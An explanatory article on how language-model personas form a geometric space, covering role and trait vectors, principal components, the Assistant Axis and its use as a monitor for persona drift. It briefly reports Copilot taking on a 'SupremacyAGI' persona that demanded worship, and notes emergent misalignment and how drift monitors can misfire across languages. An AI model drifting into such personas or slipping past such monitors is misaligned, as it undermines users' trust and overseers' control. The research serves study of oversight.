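# How many dimensions language-model personas vary along, and what the assistant axis leaves out

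## How a model's characters become points in a space

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train some of these models further to answer as a helpful assistant, but the resulting chat models can also answer as a pirate, a hermit or a demon. Each of these characters is a persona, recognisable by its voice, traits and values. To study personas, researchers record the numbers that a model computes while it answers in character. They average these numbers for each persona and treat the averages as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

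Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that the leading direction of variation among a chat model's personas separates the usual assistant from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards. If that direction held most of what matters about character, a developer could track a single number during a conversation to detect when the model had become someone else. But if harmful characters also differ from the assistant in other directions, the number will miss some of them. Whether one number is enough depends partly on experimental results and partly on what one means by a dimension.

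### Where the characters come from

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Predicting the text of a novel or a forum argument well requires some grasp of who is talking, so pre-training produces a base model that can imitate many kinds of speaker. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B identified the journalist Timothy B. Lee from 143 words of an article that appeared after the model's release. But a base model has no default character. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such quizzes are common in its training text.

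In post-training, developers adjust the model on example dialogues and on ratings of its answers until it reliably responds as one character, the default Assistant. This is the persona a chat model shows when it isn't prompted to play another. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe post-training as selecting and refining one of the characters the model learned in pre-training. They distinguish the Assistant, a character in a dialogue, from the model that generates the dialogue. They are unsure how complete this account is, and Anthropic, which employs all three, acknowledges that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is. Describing personas geometrically requires only the weaker assumption that a model's internal numbers differ in a regular way when it plays different characters.

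A model does not always keep its default character. In February 2024, users found a prompt that led Microsoft's Copilot to call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship, according to Understanding AI. Long conversations can also shift the character, as can further training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Researchers call the broad effects of such training emergent misalignment.

### From activations to vectors

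Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. The list begins as a code for the token, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At any given layer, it is therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions, or equivalently a vector (an arrow) from the origin to that point.

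A single entry in the list has no special status. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect the 117th number, for example, to stand for sarcasm. Researchers instead look for directions, each of which combines many entries.

A role vector is a model's average internal activation while it answers questions in a given role. Lu and colleagues used a typical method to compute these vectors. For each role, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to be, for instance, an oracle or an editor. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers had designed the questions to draw different replies from different characters; one was about how the model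 views people who take credit for others' work. A second language model then judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that were not. For the remaining answers, they took the residual stream at a middle layer, averaged it over all the tokens in each response, and then averaged across responses. They applied the same procedure to the default Assistant, using neutral system prompts or none. Because the questions were the same for every role, much of their effect is common to all the vectors and cancels out when the vectors are compared.

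Because a role vector is averaged twice, it cannot show how widely a character's activations vary or whether they change partway through an answer.

To compute the vector for a trait such as *calm*, the researchers write pairs of prompts, one that demands the trait and one that forbids it and asks for the opposite. They average the activations under each kind of prompt and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting trait vector is a displacement from the uncalm version of the model to the calm one, whereas a role vector is a location. The trait vector also depends on both the trait and its contrast, so contrasting *calm* with *frantic* may give a different vector than contrasting it with *cheerful*.

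### Measuring position along a direction

Given an activation h and a direction v, the basic tool is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

If v has length 1, this sum is the projection score, which measures how far h lies along v. The part of h perpendicular to v does not affect the score. The cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, giving a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, so lengthening an activation without changing its direction scales its projection score but leaves its cosine unchanged.

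### Principal components

Principal component analysis is the standard way to find the main directions in which a set of points spreads out. Suppose a model had a residual stream of only two numbers, and its four role vectors were analyst (8, 8), ghost (2, 2), judge (6, 4) and child (4, 6). The analysis first subtracts their mean, (5, 5), which leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 on both coordinates, so neither looks more important. Along the rising diagonal, the direction (0.71, 0.71), the analyst scores about 4.2, the ghost about −4.2, and the judge and the child both score 0, which gives a variance of 9. Along the falling diagonal, the judge and the child score about 1.4 and −1.4, the other two score 0, and the variance is 1.

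The rising diagonal is the direction of greatest variance in this plane, so it is the first principal component, or PC1. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance among those perpendicular to the first, and in a larger space the procedure continues in the same way. The total variance is 10 however the axes are turned, and PC1 accounts for 9 of it. Statisticians therefore say that PC1 "explains" 90% of the variance, though the word doesn't imply causation here. A component that explains 90% of the variance may still fail to separate a particular pair of characters. PC1 clearly separates the analyst from the ghost, but it gives the judge and the child the same score.

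Subtracting the mean can reverse the direction of one role vector relative to another. The analyst and ghost vectors point in the same direction before the subtraction (cosine 1) and in opposite directions after it (cosine −1). A cosine between two role vectors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers subtracted the mean.

The sign of a component is arbitrary because the procedure finds a line without setting which end is positive. Reversing PC1 would give the analyst a score of −4.2 and the ghost 4.2, and the variance would not change. A high score on PC1 therefore means nothing until someone checks which characters are at each end. Directions that researchers build by subtraction, such as Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, have a definite sign.

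### A dominant direction and a single dimension

One direction can dominate the variation among personas even when other directions are worth counting. People easily go from saying that one direction dominates to saying that personas vary along only one dimension, but simple arithmetic shows that the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

If a set of points varies along five perpendicular directions with variances of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total variance is 10, and the first component holds 60% of it, six times as much as any other. The first two components together reach 70%, a threshold that persona researchers have used. But the other four directions still hold 40% of the variance.

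The participation ratio turns a whole list of variances into one effective number of dimensions. It is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares:

(6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² / (36 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 100/40 = 2.5

The squares of 0.6 and the four shares of 0.1 add up to 0.40, and one divided by 0.40 is 2.5. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that the ratio equals n when n directions have equal variance and the rest have none. If one of those n variances shrinks, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n. It can never exceed the number of directions that have any variance. Neuroscientists use the same measure on recordings of neurons, and *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* notes that it doesn't require an arbitrary cut-off such as 70%.

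It has a blind spot of its own, however. The three lists below all give the first component the same share.

| Variances | Share of the first component | Components needed for 70% | Participation ratio | Directions with any variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 60% | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6, then forty of 0.1 | 60% | 11 | 2.7 | 41 |

Squaring makes small variances count for very little, so forty minor directions barely change the participation ratio but raise the 70% count from 2 to 11. Both figures are correct, but neither shows whether the minor directions matter. A direction that separated honest advisers from deceitful ones might hold 1% of the variance just because the researchers included few deceitful roles.

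### Three meanings of "independent"

Researchers often report that two persona directions are independent, and they may mean any of three things by it.

In the geometric sense, two directions are orthogonal if they are perpendicular in activation space, with a cosine of zero. The cosine is easy to compute, but a value that is only close to zero is weak evidence of anything. Two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.014, so we would expect even directions unrelated to personality to be nearly perpendicular.

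The statistical meaning is that scores on the two directions are uncorrelated across a set of personas, so a character's score on one does not improve a straight-line prediction of its score on the other. Principal components are both perpendicular and uncorrelated, but only for the vectors they were computed from. In general, two directions can have one property without the other. The raw coordinates of the four characters above are perpendicular, yet scores on them have a correlation of 0.8, because the analyst is high on both and the ghost is low on both. Across the same four characters, scores on the direction (4, −5) are uncorrelated with scores on the first coordinate, although the two directions are not perpendicular (the cosine between them is 0.62).

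In the causal sense, two directions are independent if pushing the model along one changes that direction's trait and leaves the other trait alone. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream while the model writes. *PERSONA* (2026) held an "outgoing" vector at constant strength and varied a "compassionate" one. Each unit of the compassionate vector moved the model's agreeableness score by 5.3 points on average and its extraversion score by 0.6, so these two directions are largely but not completely independent.

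The angles between directions inside a model don't show how many dimensions its behaviour varies along. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used five steering vectors, for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The vectors were almost perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.086 between any two, yet they shifted behaviour along roughly one dimension, from less agency to more.

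Forcing vectors to be perpendicular does not guarantee separate control of each trait. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the trait directions overlapped, such as agreeableness with openness, and removing all the overlap made steering substantially weaker. The researchers therefore corrected only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Studies also disagree on the geometry of the Big Five, the standard five-factor description of human personality. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports nearly perpendicular directions for the five traits, while *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues that found them geometrically dependent. Differences in the models and in how the vectors were extracted could explain the conflict, but nobody seems to have tested this.

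The Big Five directions in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* also differed from the directions of greatest variance. They worked better for reading personality than for changing it, and explicit personality instructions in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. A direction can therefore be useful for monitoring a model's personality even if it steers the model poorly.

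## Principal components of prompted roles and traits

The claim that one direction separates the Assistant from other characters comes from a map of 275 roles that Lu and colleagues made in each of three models. The same map gives reason to doubt that this direction captures all the differences between characters. At least four components were needed to account for 70% of the variance among roles in each model, and one model needed 19. For a second map, of 240 traits, between four and seven components were needed.

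### The map of roles

The three models are Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Lu and colleagues needed to read activations, which ruled out commercial models that run only on their owners' servers. They chose the largest open models they could run, none of which was at the frontier. They also switched off Qwen's mode for reasoning at length before answering.

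They drew up the list of roles in exchanges with another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The list includes editor, mechanic, teenager, virus and wind. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, for a total of 330,000.

A language model scored these answers from 0 to 3. A refusal scored 0. An answer scored 1 if the answering model declined to be the character but offered to help with something related. It scored 2 if the model still presented itself as an AI but took on some of the role's qualities, for example by answering as an altruistic AI when asked to play an altruist. An answer fully in character scored 3.

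Lu and colleagues averaged the somewhat role-playing answers (score 2) separately from the fully role-playing ones (score 3), so one role could supply two vectors, such as one for a ghost and one for an AI with a ghostly manner. Each model could have had up to 550 vectors, but the actual totals ranged from 377 to 463. The totals alone don't explain why Llama had the fewest. The count would fall if a model fully played nearly every role, leaving few score-2 answers, or if it rarely did so, leaving few score-3 answers.

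Mixing the two grades probably also affects the shape of the map. The intermediate vectors are averages over answers in which the model calls itself an AI, so including them should spread the points out along any direction that tracks whether the model does so.

For each model, the researchers then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors from a middle layer. They did the same for trait vectors.

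| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of role variance | Trait vectors | Components for 70% of trait variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 239 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 240 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 240 | 7 |

These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of components available. Even Llama's 19 is 5% of its 377. But Llama needed almost five times as many components as Gemma for the same roles and questions. The count for roles rises with model size, though size may not be the cause, because the three models come from different companies and also differ in training data and other ways.

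The counts give only a loose lower bound on PC1's share of the variance. In Gemma, the first four components together hold at least 70% of the variance, and PC1 is the largest of them, so it must hold at least a quarter of that, or 17.5%. The same reasoning gives minimums of 8.8% in Qwen and 3.7% in Llama. The true shares could be much higher. For example, a PC1 with 60% of the variance, followed by many small components, would also fit Llama's count of 19.

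Lu and colleagues also measured these components in ordinary chat, where nobody had asked the model to play a character. The components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. That is a large share for directions found through role-play prompts, since activations also encode topic, grammar and much else. But some of this variance may not reflect character. A direction that separates engineers from bards will also separate technical prose from lyrical prose, and ordinary chats differ in that way even when the Assistant writes every reply.

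### Reading the first three components

The researchers interpreted each component by looking at which role vectors had the highest and lowest cosine similarity with it. On PC1, roles such as evaluator, consultant, analyst and generalist lie at one end, and ghost, hermit, bohemian and leviathan at the other. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reports this pattern in all three models.

Judging by the roles at its extremes, PC1 seems to sort characters more by how they work and talk than by what they value. The roles at the far end, such as hermit and bohemian, are strange or theatrical, but few are villains. The roles at the near end are people who examine things and report on them, and they are not especially kind.

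PC1 can be compared across models by correlating the roles' loadings, or positions, on each model's own PC1. Taking the cosine between Gemma's PC1 and Qwen's wouldn't work, because the models' residual streams have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated coordinates. The correlations between PC1 loadings were above 0.92 for every pair of models. Agreement was weaker for PC2 and PC3, so a label that fits PC2 in one model may not fit it in another.

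Gemma's roles give an idea of what the later components contain, but they are labeled inconsistently. In the main text, Lu and colleagues list Gemma's extreme roles as those of the chat model. In an appendix that compares the chat model with its base version, they label the same list "Base" and give a different list for the chat model. One of the labels is presumably wrong, so the lists below are identified by where they appear in the paper.

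| Component | List in the main text, labelled "Base" in the appendix | List labelled as the chat model in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| PC1, far end | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | bohemian, hermit, wind, wraith, bard |
| PC1, Assistant end | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | engineer, reviewer, planner, detective, evaluator |
| PC2, one end | chef, bartender, playwright, amateur, podcaster | amateur, chameleon, presenter, tutor, teacher |
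| PC2, other end | synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist, ambassador, summarizer | synthesizer, theorist, architect, ecosystem, scout |
| PC3, one end | archaeologist, collector, composer, philosopher, naturalist | philosopher, simulacrum, virus, purist, avatar |
| PC3, other end | teacher, tutor, instructor, teenager, assistant | mechanic, tutor, procrastinator, fool, instructor |

Whichever label is right, PC2 appears to run from informal or practical characters to abstract and systematic ones. PC3 is harder to name. In the first list, it runs from people absorbed in a subject to people who deal with learners. In the second, philosopher is still at the opposite end from tutor and instructor, but virus is now at the same end as philosopher, and fool is at the same end as tutor.

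Oddly, in the first list, the prompted role of "assistant" is among the five highest on PC3, next to the teachers, but not among the top five on PC1. This role is distinct from the default Assistant, since the model was instructed to play it. But its placement is a reminder that being an assistant, in the everyday sense, involves more than resembling an engineer or an analyst.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these interpretations are informal. They inspected the higher components with help from a language model, comparing them with role and trait vectors, but did not steer along them. They say that understanding these directions properly would require steering experiments and quantitative tests. Without such tests, nobody knows whether steering Gemma along PC2 would make it more theoretical, or whether PC2 merely correlates with theoretical roles in this sample.

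The default Assistant's position is better established, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of label. The researchers projected the default Assistant's activation onto each component and compared it with the roles. It lay 0.03 from the edge of the distribution on PC1, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the edge on the other leading components. This difference is the main reason to regard PC1 as special.

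The Assistant sits near one end of PC1, with almost no roles beyond it, so monitoring essentially has to check for drift in only one direction. On PC2 and PC3 it sits near the middle, so a model can drift either way, and a low score would be no more suspicious than a high one.

### The map of traits

The trait map gives some indication of whether the role map's structure depends on starting from characters. Lu and colleagues used five pairs of contrasting system prompts for each of 240 traits, such as *speculative*, *dramatic* and *acerbic*. They collected 2,400 answers per trait, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. They dropped traits for which too few comparisons differed by at least 50 points, which removed one trait for Gemma and none for the other two models.

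The leading traits at each end of the first three components are below.

| Trait component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | methodical, calm, conscientious to edgy, whimsical, mercurial | calm, solemn, serious to mercurial, edgy, temperamental | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious to flippant, impulsive, visceral |
| Second | literal, efficient, concise to charismatic, curious, generous | literal, materialist, avoidant to rhetorical, eloquent, philosophical | reserved, dispassionate, detached to rhetorical, dramatic, metaphorical |
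| Third | improvisational, accommodating, empathetic to dominant, arrogant, esoteric | benevolent, forgiving, accommodating to esoteric, cynical, callous | casual, chill, accessible to technical, bombastic, specialized |

The first trait component, like the first role component, has Assistant-like qualities at one end. The researchers describe it as running roughly from conscientious to impulsive, though Llama's version is closer to a contrast between agreeable and antagonistic. It is less similar across models than the first role component, with correlations above 0.81 compared with above 0.92. The second and third trait components are still rather similar across models, with correlations of at least 0.70, and Qwen and Llama reach 0.91 on the third.

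Separately trained models arrange the 240 traits along the later components in similar ways, which would be unlikely if those components were just noise. The models probably share several dimensions of character. The weaker agreement on PC2 and PC3 in the role map may mean only that the list of roles doesn't bring out the later dimensions clearly.

Some traits that would worry a developer are not at the extremes of the first component. In Qwen, *callous* and *cynical* are among the five traits most aligned with the third component, opposite *benevolent* and *forgiving*. In Gemma, *dominant* and *arrogant* are in a similar position. In Llama, however, *petty* and *bitter* are at the far end of the first component. *Esoteric*, which a mystical persona would presumably show, also belongs to the third component in Gemma and Qwen. *Metaphorical* and *artistic* belong to the second in Qwen and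 Llama.

This result should be read cautiously, because a trait with a high cosine on the third component can still have a considerable cosine on the first. The trait components also come from a separate analysis, so a direction perpendicular to the first trait component may well overlap with the role map's PC1 or with the Assistant Axis. The trait map does show that the contrast between warm and cold characters need not be the same as the contrast between steady and erratic ones, since a callous character can be calm.

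### The same map in a base model

If PC1 tracks resemblance to the Assistant, post-training may have created it. Lu and colleagues checked this with Gemma, whose chat and base models are both available. They took the answers the chat model had written in each role, ran them through the base model, and built a second set of role vectors from the base model's activations.

The base and chat models had very similar components, with cosines of 0.93 for PC1, 0.87 for PC2 and 0.83 for PC3. These cosines are meaningful because the chat model started out as the base model, so their coordinates correspond. The default Assistant's answers again fell at one end of PC1. The lists of extreme roles had three roles out of ten in common on each component, which is less overlap than the cosines might suggest. This may be because many roles have nearly the same score near the end of a component, so small changes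 reorder them.

Each role's vector in the base model also had a cosine above 0.99 with the same role's vector in the chat model. But even two quite different roles might have a cosine close to 1 unless one first subtracts the mean. The cosines between components are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

The base model processed text that the chat model had written, rather than playing any roles itself. Both sets of vectors therefore reflect the same words, which guaranteed some similarity. The comparison does show that the base model already distinguishes an analyst's prose from a bard's along nearly the same direction as the chat model. That fits the view of Marks, Lindsey and Olah that post-training selects from characters the model has already learned. It does not show that the base model already contained an Assistant character, because the chat model also wrote the Assistant's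 answers.

### The Assistant Axis is not PC1

Having found that PC1 had the Assistant at one end, Lu and colleagues built a second direction to capture the same contrast more directly:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully role-playing role vectors

The Assistant Axis points from the average character to the default Assistant. PC1 is computed without the default Assistant, so the definitions don't guarantee that the two directions agree.

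The four imaginary characters from the previous section show how PC1 and the Assistant Axis can differ. The characters were analyst (8, 8), ghost (2, 2), judge (6, 4) and child (4, 6), with a mean of (5, 5), and PC1 was the rising diagonal. If the default Assistant sits at (8, 5), the Assistant Axis is (8, 5) − (5, 5) = (3, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Its cosine with PC1 is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Both directions put the analyst at the top and the ghost at the bottom. But PC1 gives the judge and the child the same score, whereas the Assistant Axis places the judge closer to the Assistant than the child.

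Lu and colleagues report that in all three models, the cosine between PC1 and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. These values are far above chance, so the two are closely related. But the squared cosine is the fraction of the Assistant Axis's squared length that lies along PC1, and the reported bounds guarantee only that this fraction is above about half at the middle layer and above 36% at every layer.

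Some of the rest could lie along PC2, PC3 and the later components, as it does in the example, and some could lie in a direction that no principal component contains. For instance, every role vector might have the value 4 on some coordinate, because all of those answers followed an instruction to play somebody, while the default Assistant has the value 0. Subtracting the mean removes this shared value from the principal component analysis, but the Assistant Axis keeps it as 0 − 4 = −4. So the axis may partly reflect whether a model is playing a role at all. We can't tell from the cosines alone how much of the difference comes from this.

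Steering a model along PC1 has similar effects to steering it along the Assistant Axis, and drift in conversations about therapy and philosophy shows up along both. However, limiting a model's movement along PC1 prevented fewer harmful answers than limiting it along the Assistant Axis.

Lu and colleagues recommend the Assistant Axis over PC1 because PC1 may be unrelated to the Assistant in some models. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Llama 3.3 70B in their main analysis, they found that PC1 did not clearly pick out Assistant-like characters, and the default Assistant did not project to one end of it. PC1 also depends on the choice of roles. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) compared small-scale with large-scale social roles and found that the leading component followed that scale, which had a cosine of only 0.23 to 0.35 with the Assistant direction.

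Subtracting the average role from the default Assistant, by contrast, always yields a direction with the Assistant at its positive end. The same method would produce a "pirate axis" in any model, so the existence of an Assistant Axis is not in itself a discovery. The empirical finding is that in these three models this direction lies close to the direction of greatest variance, so distance from the Assistant is also a major way other characters differ from one another.

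Writers often treat the Assistant Axis and the first principal component (PC1) as the same direction. The abstract of the original January paper calls the leading component of persona space an "Assistant Axis", and Anthropic introduces the term as a difference of means but later applies it to the leading component. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model might count as minds, also uses the name for the first component. The abstract of the later conference version by Lu and colleagues avoids the confusion by saying only that the models' activation space contains an Assistant Axis. The confusion is harmless for Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.3. It causes mistakes when someone treats a statistic about PC1, such as its share of the variance, as a fact about the Assistant Axis, or expects a new model's PC1 to work as a monitor.

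### Which characters, and in which language

Lu and colleagues think their data likely miss some dimensions of persona, because their list of roles is probably incomplete and a single system prompt is only one way to bring out a character. They suggest that long conversations, or answers that researchers begin for the model, might reveal more dimensions. They think the small number of components shows that they have captured at least the important ones, but it shows only that the roles on the list differ in few ways. If the list had left out a whole class of characters, such as pleasant, competent people who lie about their aims, the analysis would have found just as few components.

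They also doubt the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a straight line in activation space. Some of the Assistant's character may be represented nonlinearly, or stored in the model's weights without appearing in its activations.

The Assistant Axis itself holds up well when researchers use fewer roles. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it in Qwen 3 32B from 30 roles and 50 questions, chosen at random from the original lists. Their version had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, close to the 0.969 between two runs of their own procedure. This is to be expected because the axis depends on an average over roles, and leaving most of them out barely moves the average if the rest are a fair sample of the list. The result doesn't show what would happen with a different list.

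Changing the language had a much larger effect. Yoo and colleagues had a language model translate the prompts and questions into 30 other languages and built a separate axis in each. The cosines with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise cannot explain the Swahili figure. The axes from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If the English and Swahili axes pointed in the same direction, that much noise would lower their cosine only to about 0.93. No human checked the translations, so errors in them could account for some of the gap.

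Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one. The average cosine with the English axis was 0.846 for the languages with the most text and 0.577 for those with the least. Qwen also stayed in character less often in the languages with the least text, where the judge rated 38% of answers as fully role-playing, compared with 82% in those with the most. Chinese is the exception, with a large share of web text but a cosine of only 0.621. The default Assistant also lies farther from the average role in Chinese than in any other language tested. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese Assistant may be defined partly by following rules, for instance about political topics, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

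The axis's exact direction varies between languages, but in nearly every language it seems to contrast giving practical assistance with literary writing. Yoo and colleagues looked for the vocabulary items that best account for each axis, using a method that estimates how a direction in the residual stream affects which words the model is disposed to produce. In 26 of the 31 languages the first item was "recommendations" or "policies", and in four others it was "activities", "actions" or "subsidies". Words from Chinese literature dominated the opposite end.

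For a monitor, the position of the default Assistant on the axis matters as much as the axis's direction. Lu and colleagues had set a threshold on the English axis for their method of limiting drift. Yoo and colleagues projected Qwen's average default Assistant activation onto that axis in each of the 31 languages, and it lay above the threshold only in English. An alarm set at the same level would flag the default Assistant as a departure from the Assistant in the other 30 languages, even with no role-play.

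## How the number of dimensions depends on the method

Lu and colleagues gave three models the same roles and questions and needed between 4 and 19 components to explain 70% of the variance, so the count depends partly on the model. It also depends on researchers' choices, such as which characters to list and where to stop counting. The order of the components can also reflect either influence, since a contrast can come first because it is large inside the model or because the researchers happened to include many characters at each end of it.

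### The list of roles

Suppose a fraction p of the roles on a list belong to one group and the rest to another, and the two groups' averages are a distance d apart. The gap between the groups then adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. If half the roles are professionals and half are monsters, the gap adds 0.25d². If one role in twenty is a charming fraudster, and the fraudsters' average is the same distance d from everyone else's, the gap adds 0.0475d², about a fifth as much. The model would separate both pairs of groups equally well, but the first contrast could easily become PC1 while the second ranked far lower.

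Other lists of personas produce other leading components, as with the social roles in *The Granularity Axis*. Malik and ElSherief (2026) give a more extreme example in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*. They prompted two small chat models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to adopt six personas: an assistant that uses emoji, one that writes in capitals, one that answers only in Chinese, an Indian assistant, a frustrated assistant and one that refuses to answer. The first component ran between refusal and frustration, the second between the Chinese and Indian personas, and the third between emoji and capitals, with no axis from analysts to ghosts because the list didn't include ghosts.

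Lu and colleagues left the default Assistant out of their analysis, but it still fell at the edge of PC1. The researchers therefore didn't create this result by including the Assistant, which gives some reason to trust the larger map.

Some of the vectors, however, represented personas similar to the Assistant. There were 275 roles, so at most 275 of Gemma's 448 vectors can have come from fully role-playing answers, and at least 173 came from answers in which the model still presented itself as an AI. There were at least 188 such vectors in Qwen and 102 in Llama. PC1 may partly reflect the difference between these vectors and the rest. We also can't tell from the Assistant's position whether the same contrast would have come first with a different list of roles.

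The contrast along PC1 seems to reflect how the models represent the characters. The roles fall in nearly the same order along PC1 in all three models, and a shared list of roles could not produce that agreement if the models represented the characters in unrelated ways. But whether this contrast ranks first among the components depends at least partly on which roles are on the list.

A list can also lose characters after researchers write it, because chat models tend not to play some of them. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers instructed the model to show one end or the other of various traits, 54 of which had a morally harmful end. When the instruction named only the trait, the model gave too few clear examples of the harmful end for 18 of the 54, but it gave enough for all 54 when the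 instruction also named a fictional character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. Lu and colleagues discarded refusals and out-of-character answers, so their map may underrepresent the characters that the models were least likely to play.

### Choices made during the analysis

Lu and colleagues analysed the fully and somewhat role-playing vectors together, and an example shows how this could inflate PC1's share of the variance. Suppose the fully role-playing vectors lie on average 4 units from the default Assistant and have a variance of 1 in each of four directions, one of which points toward the Assistant. Each direction then accounts for 25% of the variance. Now suppose every role also has a second vector, halfway between the first and the Assistant. In the three other directions the variance falls to 0.625, because the halfway vectors are less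 spread out. In the direction toward the Assistant it rises to 1.625, because the two sets of vectors also have different averages. That direction now accounts for 46% of the variance, although the characters are the same. The real effect could be larger or smaller, and repeating the analysis with only the fully role-playing vectors would measure it.

Subtracting the mean also affects the number of dimensions. In the earlier example of the analyst, the ghost, the judge and the child, PC1 held 90% of the variance. Without the subtraction, the same direction would hold 98% of the total squared length, because the analysis would count the characters' shared distance from the origin as a difference between them. Trait vectors are less sensitive to this because each is a difference between two averages, which cancels most of what the activations have in common.

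The components can also change from layer to layer. Malik and ElSherief ranked their six personas along each component and compared the rankings across layers. The average absolute rank correlations for the first three components were 0.88, 0.89 and 0.82 in Llama, and 0.82, 0.60 and 0.59 in Qwen. Random rankings of six items would average somewhat under 0.4 on this measure, so Qwen's second and third components are only moderately stable.

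Researchers also average over different tokens. Lu and colleagues used the tokens of the model's answer, whereas Malik and ElSherief used those of the prompt, including the sentence that assigned the persona. For the emoji persona, Malik and ElSherief compared directions computed from the whole prompt, the persona instruction alone, and the last token alone. The directions from the whole prompt gave the strongest control over emoji use. The choice of tokens therefore affects the directions, but this comparison doesn't show which choice gives the most accurate count of dimensions.

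Averaging over a whole conversation could even mix two characters. Beckmann and Butlin tested Qwen 3 32B on a conversation in which the model gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. They compared the model with and without a limit on how far it could move along the Assistant Axis while writing its replies. Its position on the axis while reading the user's messages was almost the same either way. They suggest that during those messages the axis represents the user instead of the model's current persona. The result comes from a single conversation, and they call it preliminary.

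### A map built from a personality quiz

Geng and colleagues took their traits from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. About 3.4 million people had given 77 million ratings of 2,125 characters. The researchers dropped scales about things like age, looks and occupation, and scales for which the model gave too few usable answers. That left 385 scales, compared with the 240 traits in Lu and colleagues' map.

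For each scale, a language model wrote ten everyday situations in which people at the two ends would behave differently. Qwen 2.5 7B then played five fictional characters from each end and described what it would do in each situation. It answered three times per character, which gave 150 answers for each end. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers kept only those that clearly expressed the intended end. They computed the trait vectors from these answers at layer 20.

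The filter was imperfect. Four people checked a sample of the answers it kept. By majority vote, they judged that 79% matched the intended end, 15% were ambiguous, and 6% matched the opposite end. Different characters also gave somewhat different directions for the same trait, with a median similarity of 0.60. Averaging over five characters at each end should reduce this noise.

The first component explained 37% of the variance and concerned intellectual refinement. It separated traits such as *knowledgeable*, *precise*, *diligent* and *deep* from *ignorant*, *vague*, *lazy* and *shallow*. The second explained 22% and ran from warmth to hostility, with scales such as *kind* to *cruel* and *forgiving* to *vengeful*. Psychologists know both dimensions from research on how people judge one another. In 1968, Rosenberg and colleagues found a social axis and an intellectual axis in people's judgments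 of which trait words go together.

The default Assistant would presumably score high on knowledge and precision, so the first component may overlap with the Assistant Axis, but Geng and colleagues did not compare the two. Warmth ranks higher in their results than in Lu and colleagues' trait maps of Gemma and Qwen, where the contrast between benevolent and callous characters appeared in the third component. The reason is unclear because the studies used different models, prompts and trait lists. One possible reason is that a quiz about heroes and villains has many questions about cruelty and kindness.

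Geng and colleagues checked the map against the human quiz ratings. For every pair of traits, they compared the similarity of the model's two directions with the correlation between the two traits in the ratings. Across all 73,920 pairs, these two measures had a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.71 without near-synonyms, which any model that knows the words' meanings should place together.

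They then removed the first component from every trait direction and repeated the comparison. The correlation was still 0.61, so a summary that kept only the first component would lose much of what the model has in common with human judgments of personality.

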